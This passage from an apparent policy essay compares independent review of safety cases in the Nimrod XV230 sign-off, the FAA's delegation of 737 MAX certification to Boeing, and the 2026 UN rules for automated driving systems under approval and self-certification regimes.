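The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* lists the errors about the fire hazard. It is guidance from the Military Aviation Authority, the regulator that the ministry set up after the accident.

| Claim in the safety case | Condition of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protects the area | The area had neither |
| The duct is in use only while engines are starting | It was routinely in use throughout the flight, to supply the air conditioning |
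| Insulation keeps the outside of the duct cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was missing in places and was in poor condition in others |
| A fuel coupling leaks once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988, and about once a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006 |

If one leak in a million flying hours is the rate for each aircraft, more than 3,000 Nimrods would have to fly day and night to produce 30 leaks a year. The RAF's own maintenance records could have corrected that rate.

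The errors also reinforced one another. A fire needs a leak and a hot surface, and it is more likely to destroy the aircraft if nothing puts it out. The safety case understated the risks from leaks and hot surfaces, and it listed fire suppression that did not exist. It also omitted the danger of fuel overflowing during refuelling, although RAF experience had shown that such fuel could run back along the fuselage and seep in through joints.

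The project team eventually rated H73 "Tolerable". Army Technology reported that the team's leader told the inquest they had graded an explosion in the bay as "improbable", and that a higher grade would have led to further action. In November 2004, while the safety case was still in progress, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

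### How QinetiQ came to sign

QinetiQ's role was unclear from the beginning. Haddon-Cave found that the project team never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the case, and that QinetiQ never clarified its own role. QinetiQ was therefore called the independent adviser but had no settled list of things to check.

In 2004 BAE Systems presented its work at handover meetings. According to Haddon-Cave, the company gave the impression that it had finished and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open or unclassified. QinetiQ sent someone to the critical meeting without briefing them adequately, and its representatives asked no intelligent questions. Haddon-Cave later described the sign-off as taking place "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon".

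QinetiQ signed off BAE Systems' work without reading any of the reports, contrary to the relevant regulations and standards. The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash* summarises the criticism of two QinetiQ managers. The task manager signed, or approved the signing, without reading the reports. The technical assurance manager was ultimately responsible for stopping any improper sign-off and failed to do so.

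The project team signed too, without reading the reports carefully. The officer in charge of the work had delegated all of it to a civilian safety manager who lacked the experience to run it. Haddon-Cave criticised this manager for assessing hazards in a "slapdash" way and for hiding oversights from his superiors, but held that he should never have been in that position. The team then rated the outstanding risks itself. It called hazard H73 tolerable, so nobody was under pressure to fix it, let alone by a particular date.

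Anyone who read the reports could have seen that 40% of the hazards were still open, even without understanding fuel systems, and that should have been enough to stop the sign-off. The false claim about fire suppression was harder to catch, because a reviewer would have had to inspect an aircraft or ask someone who maintained one. QinetiQ failed at the easier check, so the case provides little evidence about how well a diligent outside reader would have done at the harder one.

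When the review came out, the ministry apologised for its mistakes. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*, BAE Systems responded that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", and QinetiQ said it wanted time to digest the report and would seek to learn from it. BAE Systems was right that some doubt about the cause would remain, but this does not answer the criticism that it had presented unfinished work as complete. *RAF Nimrod air crash investigation delivers devastating verdict*, a press report preserved by News Sniffer, quotes Haddon-Cave as saying that the company had been "in denial" throughout his review.

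### Independence in name

QinetiQ did well on the structural part of NASA's tests of independence because it was a separate company with its own managers. But it worked for the project team, which wanted the case completed, and it did almost no technical work of its own. Several practical conditions were also missing.

Nobody had defined QinetiQ's task, so QinetiQ could not fall behind on it or complain that someone was obstructing it. QinetiQ also lacked easy access to the documents. According to the Military Aviation Authority, the full safety case could be opened from only one computer terminal, at BAE Systems' site in Chadderton. This would have hampered a serious reviewer, though it hardly explains why QinetiQ did not read the reports it was signing for.

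The evidence about time is less direct. BAE Systems rushed its work, and the project team was busy with savings targets. QinetiQ seems to have lacked preparation more than time. A representative who comes to a handover meeting without having studied the work can do little except accept the slides, so a longer meeting would not have helped much.

Most of all, QinetiQ was not ready to object. Haddon-Cave called its approach "fundamentally lax and compliant". In his 2013 speech he described a wider culture that rewarded people for conforming rather than for asking awkward questions, and said he strongly believed in having a "Mr Awkward" at the back of the room.

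Hugh Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance* points out that Haddon-Cave's own review had no statutory powers, sat in the ministry's premises and used some staff on loan from the ministry. On an organisation chart it would have looked less independent than QinetiQ. Yet Haddon-Cave criticised ten people by name, including two former heads of the ministry's logistics organisation. He had two years, a clear assignment and a report that would go before Parliament, and these probably did more for his independence than a separate office would have.

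### A ministry that supervised itself

After QinetiQ signed, there was no separate regulator to review the safety case. The ministry operated the Nimrod, managed its support and oversaw its airworthiness. Haddon-Cave traces the decline of the ministry's internal checks in a chapter of the review called *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*.

In 1998 a team from the RAF's Inspectorate of Flight Safety reported that the Nimrod force was trying to keep up its usual level of activity with far fewer people and fewer serviceable aircraft. It warned that the fleet needed "highly attentive management". Notes of a meeting that September describe the concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". A defence review the same year began a long series of cuts and reorganisations, and the logistics organisation, which included the project team, had to reduce its output costs by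 20% in five years.

Over the following years the ministry abolished the post of Chief Engineer of the RAF, stopped carrying out full airworthiness audits and lost the flight safety inspectorate. It also removed a tier of senior officers from the chain of delegated responsibility for airworthiness. The Nimrod project leader, who had reported to that tier, told Haddon-Cave he felt "abandoned".

Haddon-Cave considered these pressures a significant cause of the accident, but not an excuse for the individuals. His argument is persuasive for the project team, whose leaders had less supervision and more work. It explains much less about the two companies, because the ministry's savings targets did not prevent QinetiQ from reading a report.

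The government accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations. In a December 2009 statement, *Nimrod Review*, he welcomed its plans for an independent airworthiness authority under a three-star officer and for a new structure of "duty holders". These plans led to the Military Aviation Authority, which regulates all aircraft on the UK's military register. The people accountable for the risk to life from flying an aircraft must now use a safety case to show the authority how they manage that risk. The authority gets its powers from a charter granted by the Defence Secretary, so it is separate from the people who operate aircraft but answers to the same minister.

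Having a regulator did not fix weak safety cases. The authority's own audits found that people in defence did not understand well how to develop and use a robust case, especially when acquiring a new aircraft. Too often the case was a collection of evidence with no argument connecting it. The authority commissioned research from Niteworks, a partnership between the ministry, industry and academia, which recommended in 2016 that the regulator endorse projects at key milestones and before an aircraft joins the register. The authority accepted this recommendation, which comes closer to prior approval and gives the regulator a chance to object before an aircraft enters service.

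The financial pressure has also returned. DE&S, the ministry's equipment and support body, published *Remembering Nimrod XV230* for the twentieth anniversary in September 2026. In it, a senior engineer acknowledges "significant resource challenges" and warns that they must not distract from safety.

### From safety cases to risk cases

Haddon-Cave thought that military safety cases in general no longer served their purpose. In his 2017 speech he repeated a dozen criticisms from the review. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft produced long documents, partly to justify their invoices. They gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and described old aircraft as they were originally designed. They also set out to argue that the aircraft was safe instead of looking for ways it might not be. Auditors then checked whether everyone had followed the process.

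Much of this had already come up at Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, which began reporting in 2001. Witnesses there said that auditors concentrated on following paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the method but reform it. He proposed renaming the documents "risk cases", to make clear that they are about managing risk and do not assume safety. Each aircraft would have a single risk case for its whole life, backed by one register of risks. Front-line operators and maintainers would have a major role in writing the case, which would be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite".

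Involving the people at Kinloss would probably have corrected the claim that the duct was in use only at engine start. Bringing the work in-house would not have been enough, since the ministry's own team rated the fire hazard tolerable. Haddon-Cave also wanted the regulator to own each risk case. This is hard to reconcile with his principle that regulation should be independent of operation, because a regulator that owns the argument has a stake in defending it. The Military Aviation Authority kept the name "safety case" and left responsibility for making the argument with those who run the risk.

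*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) treats the accident as evidence that safety cases are crucial, provided that people use them effectively. Yet in one respect the RAF may have been worse off than with no safety case. The Nimrod's design flaws predated the case by decades, but the case wrongly stated that the bay had fire protection, and the Military Aviation Authority notes that such a claim could discourage anyone from thinking further about the hazard.

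Haddon-Cave treated independence as a principle for the regulatory system as a whole, and none of his six principles for a good risk case concerns the person who reviews it. The authority's manual partly fills this gap with advice from the safety engineer Tim Kelly, who argues that a safety case regime needs people skilled at challenging cases as well as people skilled at writing them, and that organisations often overlook the challengers.

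## Boeing's 737 MAX: certification work delegated to the manufacturer

The Boeing 737 MAX had a separate regulator, which the Nimrod did not when QinetiQ signed its safety case. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could have refused to certify the airliner, but approved it in March 2017 after handing most of the detailed checking to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave false readings.

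The fullest account is the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it in harsher language than other investigators used, but it relies heavily on Boeing's emails and test records. Two other inquiries support its main findings. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and foreign aviation authorities, published *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* in 2019. The Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General published an audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, in 2021.

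### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

A new airliner needs a type certificate, which the FAA issues once the manufacturer has shown that the design meets safety standards. US law lets the FAA delegate much of the work of checking this. Since 2005 the FAA has done so through the Organization Designation Authorization, under which a company runs a unit of its own employees who make findings on the FAA's behalf. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members, known at the time as authorised representatives.

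Boeing paid these employees, provided their benefits and supervised them. Under the older system, the FAA had appointed individual engineers, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under the new one, Boeing chose the representatives with little FAA involvement, and they communicated with the FAA's specialists through Boeing managers and advisers. The FAA wanted fewer routine enquiries. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that engineers used to know they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would. The FAA can still remove a representative, but it rarely does. In one case under the older system, it took more than three years from its first concerns to refuse to renew an appointment.

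Delegation differs from self-certification because the FAA must still approve the aircraft before anyone can sell it, and it remains responsible for that approval. Delegation also differs from internal review. A peer reviewer at a British nuclear site advises the operator, and the regulator can then examine the same safety case. An authorised representative makes a finding that an FAA engineer would otherwise have made, so delegation can leave the safety case with one fewer reviewer.

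The FAA meant to delegate certification of well-understood, low-risk designs and keep the new or critical ones for itself. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, or about a third. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%.

### One sensor and a four-second assumption

Boeing developed the MAX to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. It did this by updating the 737, a 1967 design. Because the 737 sits low to the ground, Boeing had to mount the new, larger engines further forward and higher up, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. FAA rules required the resistance in the control column to change smoothly, but in one test manoeuvre, pilots pulling back on the column felt the resistance slacken.

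Boeing first considered small metal vanes on the wings, which did not solve the problem. It then chose software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too steep, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, a movable surface at the tail, to push the nose down. Every MAX had two sensors to measure this angle, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

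A false reading could therefore trigger MCAS in normal flight. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the effect as a "runaway stabilizer", a fault they already had a procedure for, and cut power to the stabilizer motor. Federal guidance assumes that pilots react to such a fault within four seconds. In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to react and found the result "catastrophic". From 2015, Boeing's internal requirements documents listed about four seconds as the typical reaction time and over ten seconds as a slow reaction that would end in catastrophe.

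The choice of one sensor depended on the assumption that pilots would react in time. Under FAA guidance, the failure of a single component should not cause a catastrophe. Boeing made the assumption about pilots in its hazard assessment, so it did not rate a false activation as dangerous enough to require a second sensor. Suppose, as an invented example, that one crew in 20 takes longer than ten seconds to react. One false activation in 20 would then be catastrophic, and a design that let one broken sensor cause a catastrophe would be very hard to defend.

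Test pilots are unusually skilled, so one slow reaction by a test pilot was a good reason to test more crews, although it didn't establish how often airline crews would react slowly. The sensors were also known to be fragile. According to a CNN analysis cited by the House Transportation Committee, the FAA had at least 216 reports since 2004 of these sensors failing or needing repair, replacement or adjustment.

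Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for the US Air Force's KC-46 tanker. That version used at least two sensors and moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and the pilot could override it by pulling back on the stick.

### More power without a new analysis

The first MCAS design for the MAX worked only at high speed and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. According to the House Transportation Committee, Boeing did not re-evaluate the changed system or analyse how single or multiple failures would affect it.

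Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the redesign. He later told the committee's staff that he had not known MCAS relied on one sensor, could activate repeatedly, or had led to a "catastrophic" result in the simulator. He said he had relied on the programme's engineers, although none of them formally reported to him.

An authorised representative had spotted the main dangers. In December 2015 this engineer asked colleagues whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures" (AOA is angle of attack, which the sensors measure). In June 2016 a test pilot found that MCAS kept undoing his attempts to trim the aircraft, and the same engineer recommended a formal investigation. When someone asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty, a colleague replied that MCAS "shuts down immediately", but it did not do so in either crash. Another engineer wrote that repeated activation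 was not a safety matter, except that a pilot could "fight the MCAS input" and leave the aircraft badly out of trim. Participants in a meeting on 22 June agreed on a small software adjustment, found "no real requirement violation" and decided against a redesign to deal with a faulty sensor.

The representative's concerns never reached the FAA. Boeing told the committee that its experts and pilots had considered the possibility and concluded that crews could manage it with familiar techniques. This was a reasoned judgement, and the day before the Lion Air crash an off-duty pilot travelling in the cockpit of the same aircraft recognised the problem and told the crew which switches to use. But it came from colleagues who were developing the aircraft. Although Boeing's internal check found the flaw, the representative had no duty to report a concern to the FAA, and had little reason to try once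 colleagues had explained it away.

### What the FAA knew

Boeing told the FAA about MCAS, but presented it as a small change to an existing function called speed trim. At a 2013 meeting about how to describe it, employees warned that emphasising a "new function" might mean "a greater certification and training impact". They decided to keep using the name MCAS inside the company but to call it an addition to speed trim outside, and an authorised representative agreed.

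Boeing had a strong financial reason to avoid extra training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the cost could have approached $400 million.

Boeing replied that its employees had repeatedly disclosed MCAS by name and described it as new. The committee accepts that some documents did so, and that MCAS was technically part of the speed trim system. It objects to the emphasis, which matters under delegation because the FAA was supposed to keep control of any work that was new or critical, and it depended on Boeing's description to identify that work.

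Knowledge of the 2016 redesign was also scattered among the FAA's offices:

| FAA office | Its role | What it knew before the Lion Air crash |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft Evaluation Group | Managed pilot training requirements | It did not know of the redesign. It agreed to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual after Boeing asked on the day it approved the change |
| Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office | Supervised Boeing's authorised staff and had delegated the MCAS findings to them | It did not know. Boeing had not updated the certification plans |
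| Aircraft Certification Office | Took part in test flights | It knew, because the change affected its tests, but did not tell the other offices |

So Boeing is right that FAA staff saw the new version fly, but the people who decided on training and supervised the delegated findings did not know about it. The 2019 panel found that the documents Boeing submitted never evaluated MCAS "as a complete and integrated function" (Shepardson and Freed, 2019, *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system*, Reuters).

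The FAA at first reserved the right to approve the two safety analyses that covered MCAS, which were the most important part of the safety argument. In December 2016, a month after receiving the latest version of the stabilizer analysis, it delegated approval of that analysis to Boeing's own employees. In January 2017 it rejected the analysis of the automatic flight system because some information needed correcting, and let Boeing's employees approve the corrected version. It certified the aircraft on 8 March.

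The FAA might have struggled even if it had reviewed the documents itself instead of delegating them to Boeing. Its draft review after the first crash concluded that an independent reviewer given the MCAS safety analysis alone could not have assessed it effectively or understood how the whole system worked. A regulator can send such a document back, but only if someone there reads it closely enough to notice the problem. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought that FAA specialists who fully understood MCAS would probably have demanded a separate paper on its use of the stabilizer. That paper would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the tail surface that pilots use to raise or lower the nose. The FAA produced 88 such papers on the MAX, and none was specifically about MCAS.

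A clearer breach involved a cockpit alert that should have told crews when the two sensors disagreed. The alert was part of the design that the FAA had approved, but in August 2017 Boeing realised that it did not work on most of the fleet. An authorised representative consented to a plan to postpone the fix until 2020, and Boeing told neither the FAA nor its customers. The FAA later said that safety rules did not require the alert, but that once it was in the approved design it had to work on every aircraft. The representatives could say that no rule obliged them to pass on what they knew about MCAS, but it was their job to check that the aircraft matched its certificate, and here it did not.

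The FAA first responded to the Lion Air crash by sending airlines an emergency directive that did not mention MCAS. The agency grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, after China, the European Union and Canada had acted.

### The survey on undue pressure

In November 2016, during the busiest period of the MAX's certification, Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives. A whistleblower later gave the results to the House Transportation Committee. Of those who responded, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

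Both percentages leave out the representatives who did not respond, and people who fear consequences may hesitate to answer their employer's survey. The first figure is also ambiguous, since the committee describes it in one place as pressure that people had experienced and in another as "potential" undue pressure. The second is more worrying for a regulator, because if nearly three in ten are afraid to report pressure, the FAA can infer very little from a lack of complaints. Teal and the MAX's programme manager, Keith Leverkuhn, both knew of the survey and told the committee's staff that they did not consider undue pressure a significant problem. According to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), the international panel also found signs of undue pressure.

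FAA employees felt pressure too. The research organisation MITRE surveyed the agency's aviation safety staff in 2019 and 2020. Only 1,814 of 7,147 replied, so the results may overrepresent people with strong views. Of the respondents in the aircraft certification service, 56% thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions, and 54% thought the FAA did not delegate appropriately. But 71% of all respondents said their immediate manager supported safety.

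The committee describes two cases in which FAA managers overruled their own experts and sided with Boeing, one over the MAX's rudder cables and the other over lightning protection on the larger 787. Ending delegation would not have changed either outcome, because FAA staff had already done the technical work and reached the stricter conclusion.

### Why the FAA delegates

The FAA has relied on delegation for more than 50 years, and aviation authorities elsewhere use it too. Its defenders argue that Boeing's engineers know the aircraft better than any outsider could, and that the government cannot employ enough specialists to repeat their work. In 2018 four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

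They can also point to the safety record of US airlines, which had one passenger death from 2010 to 2018 while operating more than 10 million flights a year. The FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, cited this record to foreign regulators in May 2019, two months after the second MAX crash.

The record is good evidence that flying in the United States is very safe, but weaker evidence about how well the FAA certifies new designs. It counts deaths on US airlines, so it leaves out both MAX crashes, although Boeing built the aircraft and the FAA certified them. It also reflects pilot training, maintenance, air traffic control and the many older aircraft still in service, so certification could weaken for years before the record got worse.

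The FAA is short of staff, which also makes delegation harder to supervise. Its Boeing office had 45 employees in 2019, of whom 24 were engineers and only 6 were senior engineers. There was about one engineer for every 60 authorised representatives. The Joint Authorities Technical Review doubted that this was enough and noted that just two technical staff covered each Boeing aircraft programme. An earlier inspector general's audit found that the FAA's oversight often turned up paperwork errors instead of problems that could bring down an aircraft.

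Delegating routine findings to people who know the product makes sense. The FAA's mistake with the MAX was to also delegate the review of MCAS, a new system that could move the tail without a pilot's command, while keeping too few experts to realise what it had delegated. The DOT Office of Inspector General concluded that the FAA and Boeing had both followed the established process, but that the FAA's guidance did not deal adequately with new technology in an existing model. Following the rules more carefully would therefore not have been enough to prevent the mistake. The process also left the FAA without a full understanding of Boeing's MCAS safety assessments until after the first crash.

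### Repairing the aircraft and the law

Boeing redesigned MCAS to use both sensors, and the FAA set up a separate panel of safety, systems and flight-test experts to evaluate the new version. The panel's work appears in the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. After a 20-month investigation, staff of the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure. These tests were meant to replace the failed assumption about pilots' reaction times.

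In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Several of its provisions respond directly to the MCAS case:

- The FAA must review and validate the assumptions about human behaviour behind a critical design feature before it delegates findings on that feature.
- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including information about systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command.
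- The FAA must approve each employee whom a large manufacturer chooses for its authorised unit, and assign advisers with whom those employees can talk.
- Supervisors may not interfere with the employees' work for the FAA, and civil penalties apply if they do.

The first two provisions would have made it much harder to treat MCAS as a minor addition. The other two restore some of the direct contact that the FAA lost in 2005. Under the law, though, the manufacturer still employs the people who make the findings.

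The DOT Office of Inspector General's 2021 audit added 14 recommendations. The FAA accepted all of them and gave planned completion dates, but the inspector general still considered it unclear whether the FAA's oversight could identify the next high-risk problem at Boeing.

The law also required an expert panel to examine safety culture at companies with delegated powers. The panel conducted more than 250 interviews and reported on Boeing in February 2024. It found that Boeing had reorganised its authorised unit, giving managers fewer opportunities to interfere or retaliate, but that they still had some, particularly through decisions on pay and on the order in which employees would lose work in a downturn. More than seven years after the survey on undue pressure, employees still doubted that they could use Boeing's reporting systems safely. The panel made 53 recommendations, and the FAA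 gave Boeing 90 days to produce a plan to address them and the faults the agency had found in Boeing's factories.

### The door plug and the airworthiness certificates

Another 737 MAX accident happened on 5 January 2024, when a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 soon after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug so that others could repair rivets, and that the aircraft left the factory without the four bolts that hold the plug in place.

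The door plug blowout was a production fault. A type certificate covers an aircraft's design, but each finished aircraft also needs an airworthiness certificate before delivery. Boeing's authorised staff used to issue airworthiness certificates, but the FAA took that power back for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. The FAA had therefore been issuing the certificate for every new MAX for four years when the plug blew out. Its certification did not reveal the missing bolts, which were hidden behind a cabin panel. To find the fault, someone would have had to watch the work or check the factory's records, which did not document the plug's removal.

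The FAA put more inspectors in the factories and capped MAX production at 38 aircraft a month, then raised the cap to 42 in October 2025. The cap gave Boeing a much stronger reason to fix its production than an earlier settlement, which took effect in 2016. Under that settlement, Boeing paid $12 million, promised a series of improvements, and faced up to $24 million in further penalties over five years. The Washington Post reported in 2019 that Boeing had missed some of its obligations and that the FAA had not imposed the further penalties. *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA's Boeing Oversight Failures*, from Senator Tammy Duckworth's office, describes a later inspector general's audit that still found weaknesses in the FAA's ability to identify and resolve production problems.

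In September 2025 the FAA gave Boeing back part of its power to issue airworthiness certificates. Boeing's staff and FAA inspectors would issue them in alternate weeks for the MAX and the 787, which the FAA said would give its inspectors more time to watch production. Given how the door plug failed, that is a reasonable exchange, provided the inspectors do move to the factory floor. The FAA had also renewed Boeing's wider authorisation for three years from June 2025.

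The same month, the FAA proposed $3.1 million in fines for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the authorised unit to sign off a 737 MAX that the member had found did not comply, so that the company could meet its delivery schedule.

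## Driverless cars: the same safety case self-certified or approved

The FAA had to certify the 737 MAX before Boeing could sell it, even though Boeing's own employees did most of the checking. Carmakers need approval before sale in Europe but not in the United States. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted safety rules for automated driving systems, which take over the whole task of driving, and wrote them to suit both arrangements. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 has almost the same technical requirements, including a safety case, but lets each country decide how to enforce them.

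The two texts allow an unusually direct comparison of approval and self-certification. For now, the evidence comes mostly from self-certification, because Regulation 185 is not yet in force and the United States already has several years of experience with driverless cars on its roads.

### Two treaties

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations administers two agreements with overlapping membership. Under the 1958 agreement, when one country approves a type of vehicle, the other members accept its approval. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that more than half of the 62 parties took part in the June vote and backed the new rules unanimously. The 1998 agreement has no such mutual recognition. Thirteen countries, including the United States, Canada and China, voted to add the rules to it.

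Neither vote obliged carmakers to do anything immediately. In a treaty notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement six months to object to Regulation 185. It takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them, meaning at least 13, object. Under the 1998 agreement, each country is expected to start its own process to bring some or all of the text into national law. A country that decides it cannot do so must explain why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

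China led the drafting of the global regulation's core contents, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026), and is adding more detailed requirements at home. The regulatory database GlobalAutoRegs lists a mandatory Chinese standard, published on 30 July 2026, that will apply to new types of vehicle from July 2027 and to all types a year later. The European Union has had its own approval procedure for fully automated vehicles since 2022, under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

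### What the manufacturer must show

The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the draft global regulation. Under the draft, a manufacturer must run a safety management system, which is the set of procedures and responsibilities for controlling risk from development until the vehicles leave service. The system must include periodic independent audits, internal and external. The manufacturer must test the driving system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and show that its simulations are credible. It must then write a safety case for the conditions in which the driving system will operate, such as particular road types, speeds and weather. After launch, it must monitor the vehicles and report dangerous events to the authorities.

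The safety case has to show that the system is free from unreasonable risk. The system must also drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", but neither requirement has a numerical threshold. At a March 2026 meeting, a Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced*.

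The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, supported adopting the global regulation but objected to its criteria. In comments to NHTSA, it argued that nobody can yet measure a competent and careful driver. Manufacturers must deal with "reasonably foreseeable" situations, but the text does not specify how many scenarios are enough. The Alliance also objected to a requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause" a collision, because no driver can guarantee that.

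These are fair complaints about a rule that companies must certify they meet. A carmaker can crash a car into a barrier and measure the forces on a dummy, but two honest engineers could disagree about whether a system drives as well as a careful person. The Alliance's preferred fallback, the absence of unreasonable risk, is no easier to measure, and under self-certification the company that wants to sell the car decides whether it meets the standard.

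### Who reads the safety case

Under Regulation 185, a national approval authority judges the safety case, often with help from a "technical service", an outside testing organisation it has designated. In a typical approval, the assessors audit the management system, examine the safety case and the simulation tools, and watch tests on a track and on public roads. They then review the safety case again before the authority decides. If the authority is not satisfied, it withholds approval and the manufacturer cannot sell the vehicle under the regulation.

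The global regulation also provides for auditing the management system and assessing the safety case, but a country without an approval authority has to decide who does this. The drafters allowed for this in a late amendment, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, that replaced "approval authority" with "assessment" in one paragraph on the safety case. Each country can choose whether its officials run tests to confirm the manufacturer's results.

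| | Regulation 185 | Global regulation, where a country adopts it | United States in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who audits the management system? | The approval authority or its technical service | Whoever national law appoints | Nobody, unless the company arranges it |
| Who reads the safety case, and when? | The same assessors, before approval | National law decides, so it could be before or after sale | The company's own reviewers before launch; NHTSA can demand documents in an investigation |
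| What is the test? | No unreasonable risk, and driving at least as good as a competent and careful human's | The same, as national law expresses it | No federal standard for automated driving, but the law forbids defects that pose an unreasonable risk |
| What if the system falls short? | The authority refuses approval, or can withdraw it later | Whatever penalties national law provides | A recall, a fine, or a state's suspension of the company's permit |

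The rules also provide for an independent review of the safety case before the authorities see it. The Alliance pointed out that the draft did not say whether the reviewer had to come from outside the company or what qualifications they needed. It asked NHTSA to accept internal reviewers with "appropriate organizational separation", because there may not be enough outside reviewers and they would need access to trade secrets. It also asked who would be responsible if a reviewer passed a safety case and the car then proved dangerous. If regulators accept internal reviewers, a manufacturer in a self-certifying country could write, review and certify its safety case without showing it to anyone else.

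Mutual recognition weakens the approval system in another way. One authority's approval opens the market in every country that applies the regulation, so a manufacturer has a reason to apply wherever it expects the easiest examination. During the drafting, Switzerland asked whether the rules on an authority's competence would also bind countries that only receive approved vehicles. The United Kingdom replied that they would bind only the authority granting the approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Dozens of countries may therefore depend on one authority's review of the safety case. If another country later finds that approved vehicles do not conform, it has to raise the problem with the authority that approved them.

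Officials are still working out how regulators should assess a safety case. In September 2026 the United Kingdom submitted a paper, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, identifying requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching provision for assessing them. In another paper, British officials considered approving a driving system separately from the vehicle. This would spare a supplier repeated assessments when several carmakers use its system, but the officials warned that companies might withhold information from one another and that legal responsibility could become unclear. Japan raised the problem of "end-to-end" systems, in which one AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to choosing a manoeuvre. An assessor can see little of how such a model reaches its decisions, and investigators may be unable to find the cause of an accident.

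The Alliance claims that no country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases as deeply as the global regulation calls for. If so, approval could at first be a formality, as it nearly was for the flight-control software on the 737 MAX. The Alliance concludes that governments should concentrate on vehicles already in use. But an authority that never reads safety cases before launch will not learn to judge them, and investigators need much of the same expertise after a crash.

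### Self-certification without a driving standard

American carmakers certify that their cars meet federal standards, which cover features such as brakes and crash protection but not how well an automated system drives. A company that launches a robotaxi service therefore certifies the car but declares nothing to the federal government about the automated driving system, and it doesn't have to write a safety case. State rules vary. California, for example, requires companies to have permits to operate driverless cars on public roads.

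NHTSA supervises the driving through three powers. Since 2021, a standing order has required companies to report certain crashes. NHTSA can also investigate a suspected defect and demand documents, including any safety case. Finally, it can seek a recall, which requires the manufacturer to notify the agency and fix the defect for free. An unreasonable risk to safety is enough for a recall, even if no standard has been broken.

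The United States helped to write the global regulation and voted for it, but has not put any of it into law. Sidley expects that it "almost certainly will not". According to GlobalAutoRegs, NHTSA told the drafting group at a meeting in October that it was updating its voluntary guidance instead, which may include chapters on safety cases and safety management systems. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027, so American companies will probably have no final federal guidance on safety cases until well after European authorities can approve cars under Regulation 185.

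The consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) told NHTSA that any American version should include an independent assessment, by the agency or by outside experts. Otherwise, it argued, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". Responding to a similar proposal, the Alliance argued that NHTSA lacks the legal authority to approve vehicles in advance, and that safety cases belong in a rule on documents and record-keeping. NHTSA could then audit them without delaying a launch.

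The two positions are closer than they look. NHTSA could require a company to have an independent assessor examine its safety case and to file the assessor's findings before launch, without requiring official approval of the car. The manufacturer would remain fully responsible for its declaration, as the Alliance wants, and investigators would have a dated record of what the company knew when it put its cars on the road.

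### UL 4600 and Waymo's own review

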